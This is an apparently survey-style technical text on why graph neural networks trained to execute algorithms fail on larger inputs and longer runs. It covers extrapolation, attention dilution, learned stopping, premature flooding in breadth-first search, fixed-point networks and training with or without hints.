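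Networks can also fail on larger graphs that contain only familiar patterns. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) points out that when nodes have no distinguishing inputs, every node in a ring has the same $d$-pattern regardless of the ring's length. After a fixed number of rounds, a network must therefore give the same output at a node in a ring of 10 as at a node in a ring of 1,000, even if the right answer depends on the length.

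The theory fits best when the answer depends on a node's immediate surroundings. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on the task of assigning each node to a community. On the task of counting the triangles in the whole graph, GIN, a standard message-passing network, did well at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs, although two other designs kept their accuracy.

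### Values outside the training range

Larger inputs can also produce larger numbers, such as longer distances or higher counts. The small networks inside a processor mostly use the function $\max(0, x)$, known as ReLU, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed what such networks do with numbers beyond those in training. Along any straight line away from the origin, their output approaches a straight line too. If $v$ is the direction and $t$ the distance travelled, then for any further step $h$

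$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The proof covers two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and learn in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, Xu and colleagues found that the output became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training range.

Suppose a network learns $x^2$ from values between −1 and 1. Near $x = 1$ the curve has a slope of 2, so if the network continues at that slope, its output at $x = 3$ is about 5 instead of 9. This error does not occur when the function is linear and the training data cover enough directions.

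It follows that a graph network should do best on unfamiliar values if the nonlinear part of each step is already built into its design, so that it only has to learn the linear part. The Bellman–Ford algorithm shows the difference. Its update takes the minimum of $d_v + w_{vu}$ over all neighbours $v$ of node $u$. A network with the same structure computes

$$h_u' = \min_{v} \mathrm{MLP}(h_u, h_v, w_{vu})$$

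where MLP is a small learned network. It only has to learn to add $d_v$ and $w_{vu}$, which is linear. If the design uses a sum instead of a minimum, the learned network has to produce the effect of a minimum in some other way. One possibility is the formula

$$\min(x_1, \dots, x_k) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{i} e^{-\beta x_i}$$

For candidate distances $d_i$ of 6 and 7 and $\beta = 5$, the smooth minimum $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta d_i}$ is 5.999. A ReLU network can approximate the exponential and the logarithm over the range of distances in its training data, but it continues both as straight lines beyond that range.

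Xu and colleagues tested both designs on shortest paths, varying the graphs' size, structure and edge weights. Building in the minimum made less difference within the training range than outside it, where the network with the minimum had far smaller errors than the network with the sum. The 2019 comparison of maximum and average showed the same pattern.

The nonlinearity a task requires can be built into the inputs instead of the network. Networks trained to predict how objects move under gravity did badly on unseen masses and distances. They did better when Xu and colleagues supplied the gravitational term for each pair of objects as an input, which left the network with a nearly linear calculation.

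Errors also depend on the training graphs. For shortest paths, errors outside the training range were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. Xu and colleagues proved that a network with a built-in maximum learns to find the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph, if the training graphs are varied enough. Rings are not varied enough, because every node in a ring has two neighbours. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) continues this theoretical work and tests Bellman–Ford networks on graphs of 64 and 1,024 nodes.

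### Distances that are too long or too close

A network that can represent the correct rule may not learn it in training. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) studied a network whose processor was linear except for its maximum. It could represent Bellman–Ford exactly, since a minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed. The network had the structure that Xu and colleagues recommend, but it still failed on long distances.

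Mirjanić and colleagues trained the network on random graphs with an average edge probability of 0.5 and weights between 0 and 1. When they lowered the probability to 0.25, which makes the shortest routes longer, accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. They then multiplied all the weights in the sparser graphs by a constant below 1, which shortens every distance but leaves the best routes unchanged. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, so the errors evidently came from the larger distances rather than the sparser graphs themselves. The error rate rose steadily as predicted distances increased from 0.75 to 1.5, and every prediction above 1.5 was wrong.

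Long distances can't explain much of the loss on CLRS-30, however, because at a fixed edge probability, larger graphs have shorter routes. The average distance in such a graph is roughly

$$\frac{\ln n + 0.58}{np}$$

which for $p = 0.5$ is about 0.42 at 16 nodes and 0.15 at 64. Extra nodes offer more ways round a heavy edge. In sparse graphs such as those in SALSA-CLRS, the number of neighbours grows only slowly and distances rise with size, so the problem is more likely to appear there.

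Mirjanić and colleagues also found that the network often chose wrongly between two routes of nearly equal length. Almost all of its wrong pointers had been right at an earlier step, whereas the real Bellman–Ford algorithm never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Only about 1% of nodes never had the right pointer.

"Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners" attributes errors between close candidates to the network's use of the maximum to combine messages. Only the winning message receives feedback during training, so if the network picks the wrong one of two close candidates, it gets no signal about the other. The paper proposes replacing the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values. For distances outside the range seen in training, it proposes multiplying all node states by 0.9 at every step to keep them within that range.

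Neither remedy helped much on CLRS-30. Mirjanić and colleagues report that a changed version of Triplet-GMPNN scored highest on 19 of the 30 tasks, and the unchanged network on 11. But they tested three changed versions, so if all four networks had been equally good, a changed one would have scored highest on about 22 tasks by chance. The unchanged network's mean score over the 30 tasks was 68.0%, compared with 67.3% with the weighted average, 63.0% with shrinking states and 65.5% with both. With a plain message-passing network, all three versions gained less than one point. The diagnosis for Bellman–Ford rests on a direct test and looks sound, but it doesn't seem to describe the main problem on most other tasks.

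### Attention weights spread out

Networks that use attention combine messages by a weighted average, and here the number of elements causes trouble even when all the values are familiar. Each element $k$ receives a score $e_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{e_k/\theta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{e_j/\theta}}$$

The temperature $\theta$ is usually 1, and lower values concentrate the weights on the highest scores. Suppose one element is relevant and its score is higher than all the others by $\delta$, while the others have equal scores. At $\theta = 1$ its weight is

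$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

With $\delta = 5.7$, the weight falls as follows:

| Elements | Weight on the relevant element |
|---|---|
| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 83% |
| 1,600 | 16% |
| 16,384 | 2% |

Each irrelevant element gets only a tiny weight, but as the input grows, their combined weight eventually exceeds the relevant element's. With 1,600 elements, the relevant element would need a lead of about 10.4 to keep its weight at 95%.

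Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed limits. If $\delta$ is now the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta/\theta}/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. They also proved that the scores stay within fixed limits in a transformer with a fixed number of layers whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The same argument works for inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1, because it only requires the inputs to be bounded. The value of 5.7 in the table is the average difference between the highest and lowest scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on a text of about 4,000 tokens.

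They then trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 items and report one of its features. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 94.3% with 64, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Accuracy falls slowly at first, so a test with 64 items, four times the training size, would hardly have shown the decline.

Lowering the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest score, but the highest score doesn't always belong to the right item. In a larger set the top few values lie closer together, so a slightly wrong score more easily puts another item first. Veličković and colleagues instead lowered the temperature only as far as seemed useful, based on how widely the weights had spread. This raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384 items. Sharpening the weights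 after training therefore recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. A version of Gemma 2B trained with the adjustment did better than the ordinary version on nearly all the algorithms in CLRS-Text.

A maximum avoids the dilution because adding lower values doesn't change it. Dilution may be one reason the graph attention network, which takes weighted averages, scored below the message-passing network, which takes a maximum, in the 2022 CLRS-30 baselines. But FloydNet also takes weighted averages and is still highly accurate at 64 nodes, so a fourfold increase in size leaves enough weight on the relevant elements for a well-trained network to stay accurate.

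## What goes wrong when the network runs for more steps than in training?

Small errors build up, and the network's internal state can move to values that training never corrected. A network can also find the right answer and then lose it by continuing to run. Larger inputs make these problems more likely because most algorithms need more steps on them. For example, a network trained on insertion sort with 16 elements has to apply its processor about four times as many times on 64 elements.

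In the simplest case, errors build up by compounding. If a network carries out each insertion correctly with probability 0.995 and never repairs a mistake, it processes 93% of 16-element lists without an error, 73% of 64-element lists, and about one in 3,000 lists of 1,600 elements.

Some algorithms can correct earlier mistakes. If a network executing Bellman–Ford makes a tentative distance too large, a later round can replace it with the right one. But a distance that is too small stays, because taking a minimum never raises it, and other nodes then compute their own distances from it.

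The values a network computes can also grow uncontrollably from step to step. *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?* (2021) reports an extreme case for a network executing Dijkstra's algorithm. The average error in its distances was about 0.00006 on graphs of 20 nodes, one million on 50 nodes and $10^{17}$ on 100 nodes. The error rate for its predecessor pointers rose much less, from 1% to 12% and then 24%. A pointer depends only on which candidate is smallest, so it can be right even when the distances are far off.

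### Knowing when to stop

CLRS-30 tests reveal little about whether a network can stop at the right step because, as *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes, they take the number of steps from the reference algorithm. In real use, getting this number would require running the algorithm, which would already give the answer.

The number of steps the reference algorithm takes can also be wrong for a particular network. If the network breaks ties differently from the algorithm, it may need more steps than it gets. If it finishes early, it may overwrite a correct solution in the remaining steps.

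One alternative is a termination network, which *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes as a learned stopping criterion. After each step it takes the average of the node states and computes

$$s^{(t)} = \sigma\big(T(\bar{h}^{(t)})\big)$$

where $T$ is a small network and $\sigma$ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1, which determines whether to halt. *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a version that training can adjust together with the rest of the network. Some algorithms also have a natural stopping rule. Bellman–Ford can stop when a round changes no distance, and an upper limit, such as the number of nodes, can serve as a backstop.

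Stopping accuracy can be misleadingly high. In 2019, Veličković and colleagues averaged the termination network's accuracy over all steps. On that measure, one false signal to stop in a 50-step run lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, even if it comes at step 5 and ends the run.

*Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on ten CLRS-30 tasks. At 64 nodes, a network given the true number of steps averaged 71.42%, and one with a termination network averaged 70.07%. The gap is small partly because the termination version scored higher on depth-first search and insertion sort, where both did badly. On the other eight tasks, the termination version averaged 79.7%, compared with 83.8% for the network given the number of steps. The largest drop was on binary search, from 94.67% to 84.33%.

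Learned stopping can work much better than this. *PAR* (2026) trains a recurrent network to track the arrangement of five objects through up to 32 swaps, and tests it on 512. The network is accurate when it runs for exactly one iteration per swap, but its accuracy falls close to zero if it runs for a few more. Stopping it with a signal trained to detect when the work is finished gave 92.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 93.2% from stopping at the true count. The standard deviation over six seeds was 16 points in both cases, so accuracy varied far more between training runs than between the two stopping rules.

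### Every training hint right, and still wrong on deep graphs

Stopping at the right time doesn't help if the network has already made errors. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied how such errors arise in breadth-first search, where the hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far.

The training set contained 6,000 graphs of up to 16 nodes, drawn with the SALSA-CLRS generator. In 99% of these graphs, every node is within five edges, or hops, of the source, and no graph is more than eight hops deep. Only 156 of the 61,200 nodes take more than five steps to reach, so training includes very few examples of the later steps of a long search.

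The main network has about 200,000 parameters and averages the states of each node's neighbours. At every step it receives a flag marking the source, its own prediction of which nodes it has reached, and the degree input, which is each node's number of neighbours divided by eight. Breadth-first search doesn't need the degree input, and the benchmark's own networks don't receive it. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi could change this input while leaving the rest of the network alone.

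The tests used two kinds of deep graph. One was a maze with 1,024 nodes, about two neighbours per node and an average depth of 403 hops. The other was a chain of up to 64 groups of 16 nodes, in which every node was linked to all the others in its group and two random edges joined each group to the next. The longest chains also had 1,024 nodes, but with about 15 neighbours per node and an average depth of 77 hops.

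Of 23 networks that differed only in their random seed, all solved every maze and 17 solved every long chain. The other six started correctly, then marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them. One made no mistake until step 16, and by step 17 it had marked the whole graph as reached. On the longest chains, the six networks marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early and none too late. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. It can corrupt the final answer because a node's parent must be a neighbour that the search reached exactly one step earlier.

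All six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs, so no check on those graphs could have identified them.

### Locating the cause

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi first tested whether the fault was in the hidden state that the network carries from step to step. They reset this state to zero every four steps but kept the record of which nodes the network had reached. This repaired five of the six failing networks and harmed none of the healthy ones. The sixth flooded by step five, too early for the resets to help much.

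The degree input triggered the flood. In training, its 99th percentile was 1.38 and its maximum, which only one node had, was 1.88. In the long chains, every node had a value of at least 1.88. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi fixed the input at 1.0 for every node, all six networks became exact. Depth alone did not cause the flood, because all six networks were also exact without this change on chains of smaller groups, which are about as deep and have four to eight neighbours per node.

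The reverse test worked too. With the degree input set to 1.9, all six networks flooded on the mazes they had previously solved, prematurely marking at least 90% of nodes as reached within 150 steps. Flooding began earlier at higher values. In one network, it began after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after two at 3.0.

These results leave two explanations. The state might count steps and trigger a flood after a certain number, or the unusual input might push it a little further towards a flood at each step. To separate them, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used a normal input for the first $k$ steps and then restored the true one. If a network normally floods at step $t^*$, the two explanations predict

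$$\text{counting: } \max(t^*, k+1), \qquad \text{drift: } k + t^*$$

For a network that normally flooded at step 16, 32 normal steps should delay the flood to step 33 if it was counting and to step 48 if it was drifting. It flooded at step 40. Under a rule fixed in advance, three of the six networks were classified as drifting, three as in between, and none as counting.

An out-of-range input can also lower accuracy even when the network runs for only a few steps. On random graphs of 800 nodes, which are only about four hops deep, the 23 networks with the degree input averaged 58% node accuracy, while networks trained without it scored 100%.

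### What repaired it, and what did not

Training on 200 dense graphs, each a chain of eight groups, in addition to the original 6,000 graphs made all 23 networks exact on all 21 test sets. Adding 2,000 shallower chains instead, no deeper than the deepest original graphs, worked almost as well. But adding 2,000 sparse grids up to 26 hops deep left one network flooding and did not fix the errors on dense 800-node graphs. The networks needed examples of nodes with many neighbours more than examples of long searches, contrary to what Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi had predicted.

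Ordinarily, an error at one step adjusts the weights through all the earlier steps that shaped the state. They also tried training in which each error adjusts the weights only through the computation at its own step. The table shows how many of 23 networks failed on the long chains.

| Network | Ordinary training | Link between steps cut |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, with degree input | 6 | 0 |
| Averages, without degree input | 0 | 0 |
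| Sums, without degree input | 15 | 10 |
| Different state update, with degree input | 23 | 23 |
| Different state update, without degree input | 8 | 4 |
| Averages, with degree input and 200 dense graphs | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the link worked for the original design but isn't a general fix. Even with that design, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested three networks further, and all three flooded once they raised the degree input to between 2.2 and 2.9.

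Sums cause trouble because they grow with the number of neighbours, much as the degree input does. Of the 25 failing networks with sums, 14 stalled instead of flooding, reaching nodes late or never, and one did both. Scaling the sums down to their typical size in training fixed 17 of the 25, so values not seen in training explain many of these failures but not all.

Some of the benchmark's own networks also flood, but the cause must be different because they use a maximum and receive no degree input. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained these networks with the benchmark's code and kept those that fitted 16-node graphs well. On the longest chains, three of seven graph isomorphism networks (GINs), one of ten pointer graph networks and none of eight RecGNNs flooded. Each of the four began flooding at nearly the same step on mazes as on chains. One GIN began at step 18, and the other three networks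 began at around steps 28, 39 and 94.

Only the benchmark's deepest test set, Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes, usually runs long enough to reveal a flood at step 18. The GIN flooded on 199 of the 200 Delaunay graphs tested. None of the ten pointer graph networks flooded on these graphs, so premature floods are unlikely to be the main reason for that design's low accuracy on them. The GIN's parent pointers come from a separate decoder, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not measure how much the flood affected them on these graphs.

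The study covers one algorithm and mainly one family of networks, and some of its statistical evidence is weak. The difference between six floods and none has a p-value of 0.031, which rises to 0.16 after correction for the eight main comparisons. Only the comparisons of sums with averages and the effect of cutting the link on 800-node random graphs remain significant after the correction. The resets and fixed inputs provide stronger evidence because they change one thing in a trained network, with its behaviour before the change as the control.

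### Dropping the carried state

If the state carried between steps causes errors, one remedy is to remove it. In *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that CLRS-30 networks don't need it, because the hints contain the algorithm's entire current state, which determines the next step. In insertion sort, for example, the current pointers and markers are enough to work out the next insertion.

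In Bohde and colleagues' ForgetNet, the processor receives only the encoded hints and inputs $x_i$, not the previous hidden state $h_i$. Mistakes can still pass from one step to the next through the predicted hints, but they cannot accumulate in the hidden state.

Removing the state makes training harder. At the start the predicted hints are poor, so the processor learns its second step from a wrong first step, its third from a worse second, and so on. The old state offers a way round these bad predictions. A second version, G-ForgetNet, therefore keeps the state but puts a gate on it:

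$$z_i = [x_i,\ q_i \odot h_i], \qquad q_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([x_i, h_i])\big)$$

An extra loss term proportional to the size of $q_i$ pushes the gate towards zero. On Floyd–Warshall, the gate let the state through early in training but had almost closed by the end. The table gives scores at 64 nodes (80 for string matching), averaged over ten runs.

| Task | State kept | State dropped | State gated |
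|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.33 | 97.12 | 74.31 |
| Insertion sort | 70.62 | 95.19 | 98.40 |
| Naïve string matching | 80.32 | 62.22 | 97.02 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.00 | 38.14 | 56.32 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 73 | 79 | 83 |

Dropping the state helped on 23 of the 30 tasks, and gating it helped on all 30. On depth-first search, the network did much better with no state than with a gated one, so the gated version still seems to have some harmful dependence on the state.

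These scores don't separate the effect of extra steps from the effects of other changes in a larger input. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi provide more direct evidence. Their version without a carried state, which is close to ForgetNet, solved all the long chains and mazes in all 23 runs. But it got only 69% of nodes right on dense 800-node graphs, because it still received the unfamiliar degree input at every step. Removing the carried state also depends on having hints that describe the algorithm's full state, since a network without hints has only its hidden state to carry information forward.

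### Training a network to keep going

Another line of work drops hints and trains networks to improve an answer over repeated steps. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) applied the same block of convolutional layers repeatedly, so that the network could run for longer on harder problems. In one task, each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far in the input string is odd, and 0 otherwise, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The other tasks were solving mazes and choosing the best move in chess puzzles.

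Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings when run for about as many iterations as in training, and over 90% when run for more. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and over 70% when run for five more iterations. Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, so they did not have to choose a stopping point in advance.

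These gains did not last on much larger problems. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that such networks solved no 512-bit strings and that their answers broke down when the networks ran for too long. The researchers called this failure overthinking. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same pattern in transformers that repeat their layers. Extra iterations extend the range of problems these transformers can solve, but too many make them perform worse.

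Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, recall, supplies the original problem again at every iteration, so the network can't lose track of it:

$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x])$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $\phi_k$ is the state after $k$ iterations and $r$ is the repeated block. The second change, progressive loss, runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution within another random number of iterations. This keeps the network from relying on the iteration number and trains it to improve flawed partial answers.

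With both recall and progressive loss, networks trained on 32 bits solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. Recall mattered more on this task, since networks without it solved almost no 512-bit strings, while those without progressive loss reached the same accuracy but took about twice as long. On 59×59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97%, compared with 83% for recall alone and almost none without recall. The networks with both changes also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel.

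Bansal and colleagues then erased the network's state after it had solved a maze, and the network solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to solving the maze in its input. The state had evidently converged to an answer that depended on the problem, so running for longer did no harm and the network needed no stopping rule.

These tasks avoid some of the difficulties in graph problems. A convolutional layer combines the same number of neighbouring positions whatever the input size, and a small region of a large maze looks much like a region of a small one. Mazes were also the easy case in the breadth-first search study, where all 23 networks solved them. The networks in that study already received their inputs again at every step, as recall requires. Adding progressive loss only reduced the number of networks that flooded on the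 long chains from six to five.

### Solving for the point where nothing changes

When Bellman–Ford has found all the shortest distances, another round leaves them as they are. Such a state is called a fixed point, and Georgiev and colleagues trained a network to look for it directly. If $H$ holds the states of all the nodes and $P$ is the processor, the network's answer comes from a state that satisfies

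$$H^* = P(H^*, U, E)$$

where $U$ and $E$ are the encoded node and edge inputs. A numerical solver uses earlier states to predict where the sequence is heading and stops when the relative change falls below a threshold. The method needs neither hints nor the true number of steps, in training or in testing. The table gives accuracy at 64 nodes for three networks trained without hints.

| Task | True number of steps | Learned stopping | Fixed point |
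|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 97.06 | 95.39 | 96.78 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 52.53 | 49.30 | 55.75 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 94.21 | 88.30 | 89.81 |
| Prim | 93.56 | 87.69 | 88.67 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.85 | 99.51 | 98.73 |
| Depth-first search | 16.89 | 29.07 | 40.62 |
| Strongly connected components | 40.70 | 39.33 | 43.63 |
| Binary search | 94.67 | 84.33 | 59.00 |
| Minimum | 97.67 | 94.00 | 97.22 |
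| Insertion sort | 27.07 | 33.80 | 86.93 |

Georgiev and colleagues report an average of 75.42% for the fixed-point network, four percentage points above the network given the true number of steps. Insertion sort accounts for all of that lead. On the other nine tasks, the fixed-point network averages 74.5%, compared with 76.3% for the network given the true number of steps. The fixed-point network does roughly as well as learned stopping on those nine tasks, so its main advantage there is that it needs no separate termination network.

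The fixed-point network's result on sorting probably comes from taking fewer steps. It took 0.026 seconds per list, compared with 0.57 seconds for the ordinary network, so it can't have been making the insertions one by one. Its main failure was binary search, where training the solver's states to follow those of an ordinary network in the same order raised the score from 59% to 77%.

A network can reach a fixed point with the wrong answer, and it can give the right answer for a while without being near one. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, proved a simple condition under which an answer is safe from further steps. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance the state moves at step $t$, and let $\mu$ be the distance it can move in any direction before the decoded answer changes. If

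$$\sum_{u \ge t} \delta_u < \mu$$

then the answer at step $t$ is final. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3. A state that moves 0.1 now and half as far at each later step will travel 0.2 in total, so its answer can never change. A state that moves 0.01 in the same direction at every step can keep its answer for about 30 steps and then lose it, which a test of 16 steps would not reveal.

Viakhirev and colleagues encouraged networks to settle by penalising how much they changed at their last step during training. The networks ran for 16 steps in training and up to 128 in testing. On Sudoku puzzles with more blanks than in training, the main network solved 19% after 16 steps and 34% with more steps. Without the penalty, it never solved more than 3%. On a task that involved finding which nodes a search can reach, the network without the penalty had slightly higher peak accuracy but lost up to 37 percentage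 points by step 128, while the network with the penalty lost no accuracy.

Of the 164 networks that had learned their task, 17 settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 points from extra steps. Among those whose state kept drifting, 22% lost more than ten points. However, the penalty does not always work. When Viakhirev and colleagues added it to one of the other designs, that design stopped learning its training examples. A version of their own network without suitable connections between positions settled more firmly than any other but solved no puzzles.

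Viakhirev and colleagues also tested longer computations separately from larger inputs. When graphs were kept at 16 nodes, networks that settled could follow paths longer than any in training. But networks that had learned to handle the training sizes failed completely on larger graphs, however many steps they ran.

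## Does supervising the intermediate steps help?

Ordinary training on hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps, lowers accuracy on larger inputs more often than it raises it. The CLRS-30 message-passing network averaged 51.0% at 64 nodes with hints, and Mahdavi and colleagues found that it averaged 60.0% without them. Some later methods do better with hints than without, but they use the hints differently, for instance to teach the network which parts of the input are irrelevant to a given step.

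### The case for hints

Veličković and colleagues included hints in the benchmark for two main reasons. The first was that inputs and outputs alone may not identify the algorithm, since different sorting methods all produce the same list. The second was that a rule for a single step should carry over to any size. A network that learned to insert one value correctly on lists of 16 elements could repeat that step 63 times to sort a list of 64. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* describes size generalization as the basic aim of training on trajectories.

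Only the second reason bears directly on accuracy, since a different method can be just as accurate.

Hints also take work to prepare. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) point out in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that someone has to design them separately for each algorithm. Hints that suit one kind of network may not suit another, and collecting them may not be feasible for NP-hard problems.

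### Scores with and without hints

Mahdavi and colleagues compared three of the benchmark's processors on all 30 tasks. The table gives average scores at 64 nodes, in percent.

| Processor | With hints | Without hints | Tasks where hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 51.02 | 60.04 | 8 of 30 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.31 | 57.02 | 10 of 30 |
| Graph attention | 44.69 | 49.53 | 14 of 30 |

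If hints made no difference and the tasks were independent, a split as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur less than 2% of the time. The 16 to 14 split for graph attention is no evidence either way. Graph attention's average rose only because its gains were larger than its losses.

Minder and colleagues made the same comparison on the sparse graphs of SALSA-CLRS. Their networks predict hints only to compute the training loss and don't feed them into the next step, so hints can help only by changing what the network learns to keep in its hidden state. These are the pointer graph network's scores on Erdős–Rényi graphs:

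| Task | Nodes | Measure | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 16 | graphs | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Dijkstra | 80 | graphs | 37.8 | 3.3 |
| Breadth-first search | 160 | graphs | 54.9 | 66.3 |
| Maximal independent set | 800 | graphs | 10.7 | 18.0 |
| Eccentricity | 1,600 | graphs | 64.6 | 83.0 |
| Depth-first search | 16 | nodes | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| Depth-first search | 80 | nodes | 41.2 | 38.4 |

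The fall from 37.8% to 3.3% on Dijkstra's algorithm corresponds to a smaller drop in node accuracy, from 98.6% to 94.2%. Even so, the average number of wrong nodes per graph rose from about one to nearly five, so few graphs were error-free. The other two networks lost more node accuracy, with RecGNN's falling from 86.8% to 32.9% at 80 nodes.

The gain on eccentricity is fairly large compared with the variation between runs, but it did not extend to every network or graph type. GIN(E) fell from 36.7% to 16.0% on the same graphs. On Delaunay graphs of 160 nodes, the pointer graph network itself fell from 76.9% to 64.4%. The differences on breadth-first search, the independent set and depth-first search are within the variation between runs.

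### Why teacher forcing hurts

The CLRS-30 networks with hints were trained with teacher forcing half the time, which probably explains part of their low scores. Ibarz and colleagues trained one network on all 30 tasks, then removed their improvements cumulatively. Bringing back teacher forcing caused the largest drop in performance, though the size of each drop depends partly on the order of removal. In networks trained on a single task, teacher forcing clearly hurt performance on the sorting algorithms and Kruskal's algorithm but helped on naïve string matching.

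Giving the network true hints during training makes training differ from testing, where it receives none. If each training step has a 50% chance of receiving the true hint, the network runs on its own predictions for only two steps at a time, on average. At test time, sorting 64 elements by insertion takes 63 steps. The network therefore learns to rely on correct hints and gets little practice at continuing from a slightly wrong one.

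The original baselines needed teacher forcing to keep training stable. Some hints are numbers with no upper limit, such as distances. The network re-encodes its predicted number at every step, so an error can grow along the trajectory until the loss becomes enormous. Ibarz and colleagues initialized the encoders for these numbers with smaller weights and limited the size of each weight update, which let them remove teacher forcing altogether.

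They also changed how predictions are fed back into the network. The earlier networks rounded a predicted pointer to a single node before feeding it back, so training could not use an error at a later step to correct the earlier step that caused it. The new version feeds back the probabilities, such as 0.6 for one node and 0.4 for another, which makes these corrections possible. Without this change, the networks did worse on sorting and naïve string matching.

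In 11 of the 30 tasks, one hint recorded an order of the nodes that never changed during a run, so it carried no information about the algorithm's progress. Predicting this hint only required copying, but a network could overfit to the values it saw at the training size, so Ibarz and colleagues made the hint an input.

### Whether the network uses the hints it predicts

Even without teacher forcing, a network can learn to predict hints without using them to find the answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova looked for this in networks trained on insertion sort. They ran each network on lists of 64 elements, decoded the predecessor pointers after every step, and counted how many already matched the network's own final answer.

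A hint-trained network has two decoders that can produce pointers at intermediate steps, one for hints and one for the output. The pointers from one decoder were only weakly related to the final answer, while those from the other approached it gradually, roughly in the order of the original algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova conclude that the network may learn the hint sequence as a separate task. The network trained without hints learned to place many elements at once and had almost all of its final pointers after the first few steps.

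In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) give another reason why ordinary hints do little to improve the final answer. CLRS-30 networks receive the original input again at every step, so they can work on the problem directly and rely less on the predicted hints. According to the paper, hints make networks follow the algorithm's trajectory more closely but improve the accuracy of the output much less.

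### Training without hints

A fair comparison also requires a good network without hints. In the standard code, switching off hints removes both a training target and the stage of computation in which the network decodes its predicted hints and encodes them again.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept the stage where the network writes intermediate values and reads them back, but did not train those values to match a target. Their network writes one value for each pair of nodes at each step. They also removed the position labels from tasks where the answer doesn't depend on them, and set the number of steps from the size of the input instead of from a reference algorithm. With these changes, a Triplet-GMPNN without hints scored higher than the same design with ordinary hints on 14 of 18 tasks.

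They then added a loss based on knowledge about the problem instead of a particular algorithm. Every sorting method that works by comparing elements takes the same steps on two lists whose elements are in the same relative order. The lists [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] and [0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1] are an example. Suppose $a_i$ is the network's state for element $i$ of the first list at some step, and $b_i$ its state for the corresponding element of the second, each after a small learned transformation. The added loss is

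$$-\log \frac{e^{a_i \cdot b_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{a_i \cdot b_j}}$$

The loss is small when an element's state in one list is closer to the state of its counterpart in the other list than to the states of the other elements. This pushes the network to work with ranks, which mean the same thing in both lists, instead of the particular numbers. The network can still sort by any method.

The extra loss raised the sorting score from 90.67% to 98.74%. The best earlier result was 95.16%, from a method that uses hints. The standard errors are a little over one point each, so the improvement over that result is probably real. One trained design covers all four sorting tasks, because without hints they differ only in the number of steps. Before the extra loss was added, the number of steps made little difference, with scores between 89.66% and 91.05% for the step counts of the four reference algorithms.

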